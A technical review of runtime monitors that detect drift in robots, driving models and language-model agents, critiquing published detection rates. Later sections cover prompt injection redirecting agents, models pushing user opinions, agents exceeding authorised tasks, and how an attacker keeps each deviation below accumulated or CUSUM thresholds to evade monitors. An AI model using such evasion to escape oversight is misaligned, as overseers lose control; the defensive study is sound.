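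The result on a real humanoid robot was much weaker. Without further training, ActProbe classified 11 of 24 runs correctly, and the two other monitors classified one and five correctly. Always raising an alarm or never raising one, whichever was right more often, would have been correct in at least 12 runs, yet Huang and colleagues present the result as a successful transfer from simulation.

Plan comparisons also depend on the camera. If the video freezes, the policy keeps receiving the same image and may keep making similar plans. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a monitor for such cases that checks whether the images, the robot's joint measurements and the planned actions form a physically possible sequence. The joint measurements provide independent evidence because a frozen camera does not affect them.

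### Predicting the next image

A world model is a neural network that predicts future observations from the current one and the robot's actions. The difference between the predicted and actual observations is the closest equivalent of an innovation for a robot without an explicit state estimate. This difference should reveal some failures that a plan comparison misses, such as an object slipping from the gripper while the policy continues unchanged.

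In an early experiment with a related idea, Baydoun, Rayanbakhsh and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Perspective Approach to Anomaly Detection for Self-Aware Embodied Agents*, recorded a vehicle patrolling a rectangular route. They trained networks on normal laps to predict, from one camera image, the motion between that image and the next. They also tracked the vehicle's position with Kalman filters. When the vehicle swerved around a standing pedestrian, both the image error and the position innovation rose above their thresholds. The image error had already risen slightly when the pedestrian came into view, before the vehicle turned.

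The vehicle was right to swerve, so the alarm marked an unusual situation rather than a mistake. Baydoun and colleagues show the signals over time but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

Seligmann and colleagues consider prediction errors noisy for camera images and say they take a lot of computation. Calculating them also requires a second trained model. A moving shadow may change thousands of pixels, compared with only a few for a slightly misplaced grip. Some newer monitors, such as Foresight and ContactGuard, both cited in *ReAP* (2026), use a world model's compressed internal representation instead of raw pixels, which may reduce the noise. But if a robot confidently puts a cup on the wrong shelf, a good world model will predict that outcome from the robot's actions, so the prediction error will stay small.

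### A driving model that states its reasoning

Some driving models write a short explanation along with each planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether a monitor could use this text to check the path. The paper studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that outputs a sentence such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" and a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

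The basic check uses a language model as a judge to compare the explanation with the path from the same planning step, so it is not a temporal consistency check. The judge needs information about the shape of the road. In one example, the explanation described a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved to the right, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. With lane positions included in the input, the best judge detected 81% of mismatches with a precision of 84%.

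The alarm rule takes time into account because the model makes a new plan about every tenth of a second, and a bad plan may be replaced before the car has followed much of it. Yu and colleagues used a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, to test several rules on 92 cases with enough planning history, 25 of which contained a mismatch. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

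| Alarm rule | Precision | Recall | Mismatches caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 0.58 | 0.88 | 22 | 16 |
| Two flags in a row | 0.88 | 0.60 | 15 | 2 |
| Three flags in a row | 0.85 | 0.44 | 11 | 2 |
| Two of the last three | 0.54 | 0.76 | 19 | 16 |

Requiring two flags in a row removed 14 false alarms and lost seven correct ones. Requiring a third brought no further benefit. The lost alarms may matter less than one would think from the recall, because Yu and colleagues labelled only the final plan in each sequence. In some of these cases the previous plan may have matched its explanation, so the judge would have been right not to flag it.

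The rule adds only a tenth of a second in principle, but this judge took about 30 seconds per plan. A faster judge took about 0.1 seconds but had more false alarms in the single-step test. Nobody has yet tested whether acting on the alarms makes driving safer.

The check also depends on the explanation being reliable. Yu and colleagues first judged 150 explanations by hand and found 50 unreliable, mostly because they described things the images did not support. They excluded these from the monitor tests, but a car on the road could not screen explanations by hand. If the model wrongly reports that a vehicle in the next lane is directly ahead, and its planned path keeps a distance from that vehicle, the explanation and the path agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

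Among the 100 reliable cases, nine paths were unsafe, and seven of these contradicted their explanations. With every judge, the check with lane positions flagged all seven, but it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe paths. The other two unsafe paths matched their explanations, as did five of 15 unsafe paths from a separate set of hazardous scenes. For comparison, a rule that ignores the text and raises an alarm when another road user is within two seconds' reach flagged four of the nine unsafe paths and 33 of the safe ones.

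## Tests on language-model agents

A language-model agent provides only a running text of its actions and their results to track, rather than a position or velocity. To apply a temporal consistency check, an engineer has to decide what counts as the state, what that state predicts, and what to measure.

### What to compare

| State | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the task or the agent's reasoning | The next text will have a similar embedding | Distance to the embedding of the next text |
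| Written record of goals and facts | The next step will fit the record | A judgement, usually by another language model |
| Internal activations | They will resemble those in correct runs | Activations while the model writes |
| Sequence of actions | The next action will follow the usual order | The action itself |

None of these comes with a stated uncertainty. A Kalman filter calculates how large its next innovation should be, but a distance of 0.4 between two embeddings can't be interpreted until someone has measured the usual distances in normal runs.

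A language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a monitor can calculate the surprise in bits, as it can for a robot with explicit beliefs. But these probabilities reflect wording rather than truth, so a true statement in unusual words is more surprising than a common misconception.

Activations may reveal more, though perhaps only briefly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites a finding that the first token of a made-up passage is much easier to detect than later ones, with scores near 0.8 for the first and near 0.5, no better than guessing, for the rest. A sudden detector offset leaves a similar pattern in a Kalman filter, where the first innovation is the largest. Reading activations also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models lack.

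### A Kalman-style monitor for a search agent

Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, adapted the Kalman cycle to an agent that searches for passages of text to answer a question. The agent's state is a vector $\hat{x}_t$, which also serves as its prediction of the next passage. The search tool returns a passage with embedding $y_t$, and the innovation is the cosine distance between the two:

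$$\nu_t = 1-\cos(\hat{x}_t, y_t), \qquad e_t = \frac{\nu_t^2}{S}, \qquad D_t = \frac{e_t+e_{t-1}+e_{t-2}}{3}.$$

$S$ is the average squared distance in normal runs. The monitor raises an alarm when $D_t$, the average of $e_t$ over three steps, exceeds the 95th percentile of its values in normal runs. Suppose distances are normally around 0.4, so $S$ is 0.16. Three passages at distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55 then have energies $e_t$ of 1.56, 2.25 and 1.89, so $D_t$ is 1.90.

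The formula resembles the NIS, but $S$ is a single fixed number, so the expected innovation does not grow when the agent has good reason to be uncertain. Cosine distance is also never negative, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel, and even suitable passages are usually some distance from the agent's state.

The test used 120 episodes of 30 steps each, with questions from HotpotQA that require several passages to answer. From step 5 onwards, the search tool ran a query from a different question, so it returned real passages that were irrelevant to the task. After an alarm, the controller could return to an earlier state (rollback), reduce the influence of new passages (gain modulation) or use another tool. The table compares the full controller with versions that lack some of these measures.

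| Version | Episodes with an alarm | Alarms followed by recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery measures | 7% | 0% |
| Full controller | 79% | 3% |
| Without rollback | 100% | 11% |
| Without gain modulation | 100% | 19% |
| Without another tool | 78% | 0% |

On average, the full controller raised its alarm 7.8 steps after the misrouting began. The 3% recovery rate corresponds to about three episodes, which took four steps on average. No episode recovered without a change of tool, which makes sense because the original tool kept supplying the wrong passages.

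The higher recovery rates in the table are not necessarily better. The test counts an agent as recovered once $D_t$ falls below 85% of the alarm threshold, and an agent can get there by accepting the wrong passages. According to Or, the 19% recovery rate without gain modulation comes from such aggressive adaptation.

Adaptation is also the proposed explanation for the 7% in the top row. An agent that moves its state 35% of the way towards each new passage soon predicts the wrong passages well if they resemble one another, just as a Kalman filter comes to follow a false drift. This agent had moved far from the original question, as measured by the distance between its current state and its state at the start of the task. The monitor did not use that distance for its alarms.

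However, adaptation does not explain the gap between 7% and 79%. In the published algorithm, the recovery measures start only after an alarm, so all versions should behave alike until the first alarm and should raise one equally often. For the same reason, removing rollback should not raise the alarm rate to 100%. The versions must have differed in some other way that the paper does not describe.

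### How many alarms would occur by chance

An episode of 30 steps contains 28 windows of three steps. If each has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold in normal operation, and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{28} = 0.76.$$

About 76% of normal episodes would then trigger an alarm. The windows are not independent, though, because neighbouring ones share two steps. If the individual steps are independent, the ten windows that share no steps alone give a rate of 40%, so the true rate lies between 40% and 76%. The rate could be much lower if some questions produce large distances throughout, because the false alarms would then be concentrated in a few episodes.

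Or reports no alarm rate for normal episodes, so the 79% is hard to interpret. If the windows were independent, chance alone would produce an alarm after the misrouting began in about 74% of episodes, with an average delay of ten steps. The 7% for the adapting agent suggests that chance alarms are rarer, but adaptation may have made that agent's innovations smaller than in a normal run. The paper states that detection came before task failure but gives no task results.

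An engineer can avoid the problem by setting the threshold for a whole run instead of a single window, just as conformal prediction can treat a whole drive as one case. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this for any score that a verifier, such as another language model, gives to an agent's steps. From recorded runs, they train a simple classifier to estimate the probability $g_t$ that a run will succeed, given its scores so far. With $\pi$ as the overall share of successful runs, the evidence of failure is

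$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Suppose 60% of runs succeed. If the current run's estimated chance of success drops to 20%, $M_t$ is 4 × 1.5, or 6. If it drops to 5%, $M_t$ is 28.5. With perfect estimates, a threshold of 20 would flag at most 5% of successful runs, however many steps they took. Because the estimates are imperfect, Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest $M_t$ in each successful calibration run and set the threshold from those maxima. It takes at least 59 such runs to be 95% confident that false alarms will stay below 5% of successful runs.

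In tests on six datasets with three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives. On one dataset, stopping runs that looked likely to fail kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many reasons they may differ, including new users, updated documents and changes to the model itself.

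Small calibration sets are another weakness. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) detects when an agent departs from its intended role by comparing prompts with example texts. It sets its thresholds on 100 synthetic prompts, 50 of them normal. Even if none of the normal prompts triggered an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%.

### Comparing written reasoning over time

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) monitor the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. They compute one average embedding for up to 500 approved examples and another for the 100 most recent examples, then measure the cosine distance between them. This can reveal a lasting change in how an agent reasons, but a single bad run hardly affects an average of 100.

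Their calibration shows that a threshold can be too low if it is set by splitting the 500 approved examples in half and measuring how far apart the two halves usually are. The variance of that comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. In operation, the monitor compares 500 examples with 100, which gives 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. The typical squared distance is therefore 50% larger even if nothing has changed. With 128-dimensional vectors, random variation is small compared with this difference, so about 90% of normal agents exceeded a threshold meant to flag only 5%.

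Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected this by drawing samples of the right sizes. In their simulation, all ten normal agents then stayed below the threshold, and all seven agents with a large artificial drift exceeded it. The vectors were synthetic, so the test shows that the calibration works but doesn't measure how much real reasoning changes when an agent starts to fail.

A more basic limitation is that written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind an action. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a model's explanation can omit input features that influenced its answer. They therefore treat a large change in the written reasoning as a reason for human review, but don't take the absence of change as proof that the underlying computation is the same.

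### Justified revision or drift

A good agent must change its beliefs when it receives new evidence, so a change is not in itself an error. Suppose a user tells an assistant they would never buy an electric car because charging takes too long. Three weeks later, they mention they have driven one that charged in twenty minutes and would now consider buying it.

In another version of the conversation, the user learns nothing new about charging. But the assistant has praised electric cars in every session, and the user eventually replies that the assistant is probably right. On a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour), the user's opinion may move from −0.6 to 0.2 in both versions. A monitor that compares the opinion before and after gets the same innovation of 0.8 each time. It can tell the two causes apart only by checking what new information the user received.

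*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a test built around the distinction between revision, a change of opinion caused by evidence, and drift, a change caused by pressure from the model. The dataset contains 2,400 series of conversations, each with 10 to 50 sessions. People wrote 40% of the series and a language model generated the rest. A schedule determines whether a session introduces evidence, contradicts an earlier opinion, applies pressure without evidence or leaves the opinion unchanged. Three annotators scored the user's opinion after each session, with a log of any new facts to consult. Their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

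The Evidence Sensitivity Index measures how well a model distinguishes evidence from pressure. It equals the share of evidence sessions in which the model noticeably changes its estimate of the user's opinion, minus the share of pressure-only sessions in which it does so. A model that updates in 80% of evidence sessions and 30% of pressure-only sessions scores +0.5. The table shows results for some of the seven models, all now old, when they could also retrieve earlier sessions.

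| Model | Accuracy after evidence (0 to 1) | Evidence Sensitivity Index (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | +0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | +0.63 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.55 | +0.19 |

Myakala and colleagues conclude that models that follow real changes of opinion well are worse at resisting drift. That conclusion relies mainly on another measure, the Drift Coherence Score, whose definition is flawed. In sessions with pressure alone, the score compares the direction the model's estimate moved with the direction the user's true opinion moved. If the true opinion did not move, the model gets a perfect score whatever it did. If the true opinion moved slightly, a model that tracked the movement correctly gets a bad score.

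The tested models also read finished transcripts and estimated the user's opinion. The scores therefore measure how well a model tracks opinions, not how far it would push a real user. A runtime monitor would not have the schedule, so it would have to judge whether a session contained evidence and how good that evidence was.

### Answers that rely on outdated facts

Agents also make the opposite mistake of keeping a belief after the facts have changed. Suppose a user sets a monthly budget of $2,000 and asks an assistant to put 10% of it into savings. Later the budget rises to $3,000. An assistant that still gives the savings amount as $200 is consistent with its earlier answers, so a check against those answers would not detect the error.

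*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first measured failures caused by outdated state in an existing memory test, where the model received every fact it needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Language-model judges from two model families both attributed 16 of the failures to outdated state. But agreement beyond chance between judges of different families was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect, and human annotators blamed outdated state less often than the judges did.

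The paper's own benchmark, StateMemBench, takes its labels from a program rather than from such judgements. The program generates each scenario as a sequence of events, such as a new rule, a changed value or a withdrawn decision. Replaying the events gives the correct answer, and deliberately flawed ways of reading them give the outdated one. A language model then turns the events into a conversation. The benchmark has 234 scenarios with 322 questions.

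Given the full conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer 15% of the time and the targeted wrong answer, often an outdated value, 64% of the time. Fan and colleagues added StateMem, a written record that marks replaced facts as inactive and flags conclusions that depended on them. Current answers rose to 36% and targeted wrong answers fell to 49%. These gains may overstate StateMem's benefit because it was designed around the same kinds of mistakes that the benchmark tests. The models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

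Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found a similar problem in more capable models. They turned 125 tasks, including programming and mathematics problems, into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws requirements. They scored the results with the original tasks' graders, many of which run automatic tests. The eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when given the final version directly, but only 18% to 26% after the hardest conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, dropped from 59% to 18%.

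Conversations with revisions scored 0.47 on average, while equally long control conversations without revisions scored 0.73, close to the 0.78 for a single message, so length alone did not cause the decline. Keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised the score on a medium-difficulty version from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfect list raised it only to 0.55, so models can act on outdated information even when given the correct state.

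### When errors remain consistent

A written record can help an agent give better answers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) examined the separate question of whether a monitor can tell from the answers alone that the agent has lost track. In conversations of 100 turns, models had to track changing quantities, such as the stock in a warehouse, and answer a question at every turn. A solver calculated the correct answers.

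Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. When each model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation, its accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

The signals that a monitor could use without knowing the correct answers gave little warning that accuracy was falling. Logical coherence measures whether successive reasoning steps contradict one another, and consistency measures whether repeated answers agree. Both fell far less than accuracy. Stability, which compares the wording of repeated answers, rose. A wrong answer can still be coherent and consistent. Suppose a warehouse holds 40 crates but the model believes it holds 60. After ten crates leave, the model answers 50 instead of 30. The subtraction is correct, the answer fits the previous one, and the model may repeat it each time it is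 asked.

Şenol applied five change detectors, including CUSUM, to sliding-window averages of these signals, usually over 20 turns, and set the thresholds using conversations with no scheduled change. To count as an early warning, a signal had to trigger an alarm before the corresponding alarm on accuracy, keep to the set false-alarm rate, and work across models. No signal met all three conditions.

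Part of the reason is that one conversation contains little data. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, its accuracy over 20 turns has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a ten-point drop could easily be ordinary variation. From a single conversation, the tested monitors could reliably detect only very large drops. The study used older models, and the signals based on repeated answers were complete for only one of them, GPT-4o-mini. Better signals may exist, but these results give no reason to expect much from checking an agent's answers against one another.

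### Comparing each step with the original task

A monitor can instead compare every step with the task the user authorised. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a monitor called RGE, named for the role, goal and evidence it tracks. It checks whether the agent is doing more than the user allowed, is still pursuing the requested goal, and has received information that supports its actions.

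A language model first lists what the task requires. At each step, it fills in a fixed form about the latest action, and the rest is ordinary arithmetic. The program turns the form into three deviations between 0 and 1, combines them into a score $u_t$, and accumulates that score over time:

$$s_t = \gamma s_{t-1} + u_t.$$

The factor $\gamma$ gives older deviations less weight. The monitor can raise an alarm because of one large deviation or because smaller ones add up.

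The test set has 248 runs of an agent in three settings: using a desktop computer, analysing company reports and querying patient records. Of these runs, 80 are normal, 81 start normally and then drift from the task, and 87 look consistent throughout but leave part of the task undone, rely on weak evidence or continue after the task is complete. When either of the two larger language models filled in the forms, RGE's F1 score for drift exceeded 93% in all three settings, and at least 95.8% of normal runs triggered no alarm.

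RGE did much worse on the runs that looked consistent throughout. Its median F1 score was 18%, and scores ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the setting and the language model. The best results came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when a task is complete, so any further action stands out. An agent that reads reports, by contrast, may have good reason to check a figure twice, and nothing in the environment shows whether the second check was necessary.

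He and colleagues also tested nine signals measured one step at a time, such as the model's uncertainty, on a separate set of runs in which agents misused ordinary system tools. The best of these signals ranked a drifting run above a normal one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores for role, goal and evidence reached at least 97% on the same runs, but they were based on completed runs, which provide more information than a live monitor would have.

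The high scores for drift call for some caution because the researchers designed each drifting run to violate role, goal or evidence, which is exactly what RGE checks. There are also few normal runs. A rate of 95.8% matches 23 of 24 runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from almost zero to about 21%.

### Rules for programming agents

Programming agents usually follow a known order of work: find the bug, reproduce it, change the code and test the change. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, use this order to predict what an agent should do. Their system, LivePlan, raises an alarm if the agent skips a phase, repeats the same actions or stays in one phase for too long. It blocks serious violations, such as submitting an untested change, but for milder ones it lets the agent continue and adds advice.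 A stronger language model often writes the advice, while fixed rules trigger the alarms.

The table shows the share of problems solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult programming tasks. The middle column gives results for a version without the rules, in which the stronger model reviewed the agent's work every five steps.

| Model doing the work | Without help | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
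|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

LivePlan solved 5 to 15 percentage points more problems than the unaided agent. Much of this gain probably came from the stronger model's advice, since periodic advice also helped. Better timing accounts for the remaining 2 to 5 points.

Liu and colleagues define drift as a departure from common expectations about how a run should go, which is broader than what their rules cover. They acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete, so LivePlan can miss cases. The number of problems solved shows that the interventions were useful on balance, but it doesn't measure how many alarms were justified. An agent that completes every phase in the right order but writes a faulty change breaks none of the rules.

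### Undoing the damage

Detecting drift is less useful if the agent cannot return to its task. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues trained a small language model to review an agent's steps and find where it left the task. If the agent has only read information since then, the system deletes the later messages and lets it continue from that point. If the agent has sent an email or transferred money, the system calls a human, because deleting messages will not undo those actions.

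In a test on 40 tasks with simulated apps, researchers inserted a malicious instruction that gave the agent a different, read-only task. The agent completed none of the original tasks without recovery and 27.5% with it, compared with 35.3% when there was no malicious instruction. The recovery system did not have to detect the drift, because it was told where the drift was suspected to have started. A monitor that raises its alarm eight steps late would give it a worse estimate of that point, and the agent might already have done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

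### Manipulation over many turns

Someone trying to misuse an agent can spread the attempt over many requests that each look harmless and go only slightly further than the last. For example, an agent asked to fix one setting may then agree to review related settings, collect them in a file, and finally send the file elsewhere.

Suppose each request turns the embedding of the conversation by five degrees in the same direction. The cosine distance between successive texts is only 0.004. A state that moves 35% of the way towards each new text lags about 14 degrees behind, which gives an innovation of 0.03. But after twelve requests, the conversation has turned 60 degrees from the original task, a distance of 0.5. Comparing each text with the original task therefore reveals a change that comparisons with the recent past miss. However, a user who openly changes the task produces the same distance,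 so the monitor also has to record which changes the user has authorised.

Accumulating evidence helps detect slow manipulation, but it still misses deviations that stay small enough. In RGE's formula, a constant deviation $u$ adds up to at most $u/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ were 0.9 and the alarm level 1, an attacker who kept every deviation below 0.1 would never trigger the accumulated alarm. An attacker could similarly evade a CUSUM test by keeping every deviation below its allowance.

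*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) calculates how much can pass a sequential test before it raises an alarm. The test counts unwanted events over up to $H$ episodes and compares them with an accepted rate $p_0$. Apart from a small correction, if no alarm has occurred, the number of events $K_t$ after $t$ episodes satisfies

$$K_t - p_0 t \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,H\,\ln(H/\alpha)},$$

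where $\alpha$ is the probability of a false alarm over the whole period. For 1,000 episodes and a 5% false-alarm probability, the limit is about 70 events above the accepted number. For 100,000 episodes it is about 850. The excess per episode therefore falls from 7% to less than 1%, but the total damage can still grow. The calculation also assumes that the monitor can recognise each unwanted event, which is difficult if the manipulation works by making every step look acceptable.

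Results for detectors that accumulate evidence are mixed. RGE detected most of the drifting runs in which the agent gradually took on a different goal. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses CUSUM to accumulate the model's uncertainty about each next token within a single prompt, in order to find endings that an attacker has optimised to mislead the model. Like the robot monitor STAC, the main version has no allowance for ordinary noise. Its threshold is chosen to maximise the F1 score on training prompts, not to fix a false-alarm rate. Neither test involves a person who adapts to the monitor over a long conversation.

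An attacker could also target the monitor. RGE uses a language model to read the agent's actions and their results, and those results may contain text the attacker wrote. El Hamraoui and colleagues require that the recovery system not be misled by the same malicious content that misleads the main agent. One way to limit this risk is to check actions against permissions that the user set at the start and that later messages cannot change.
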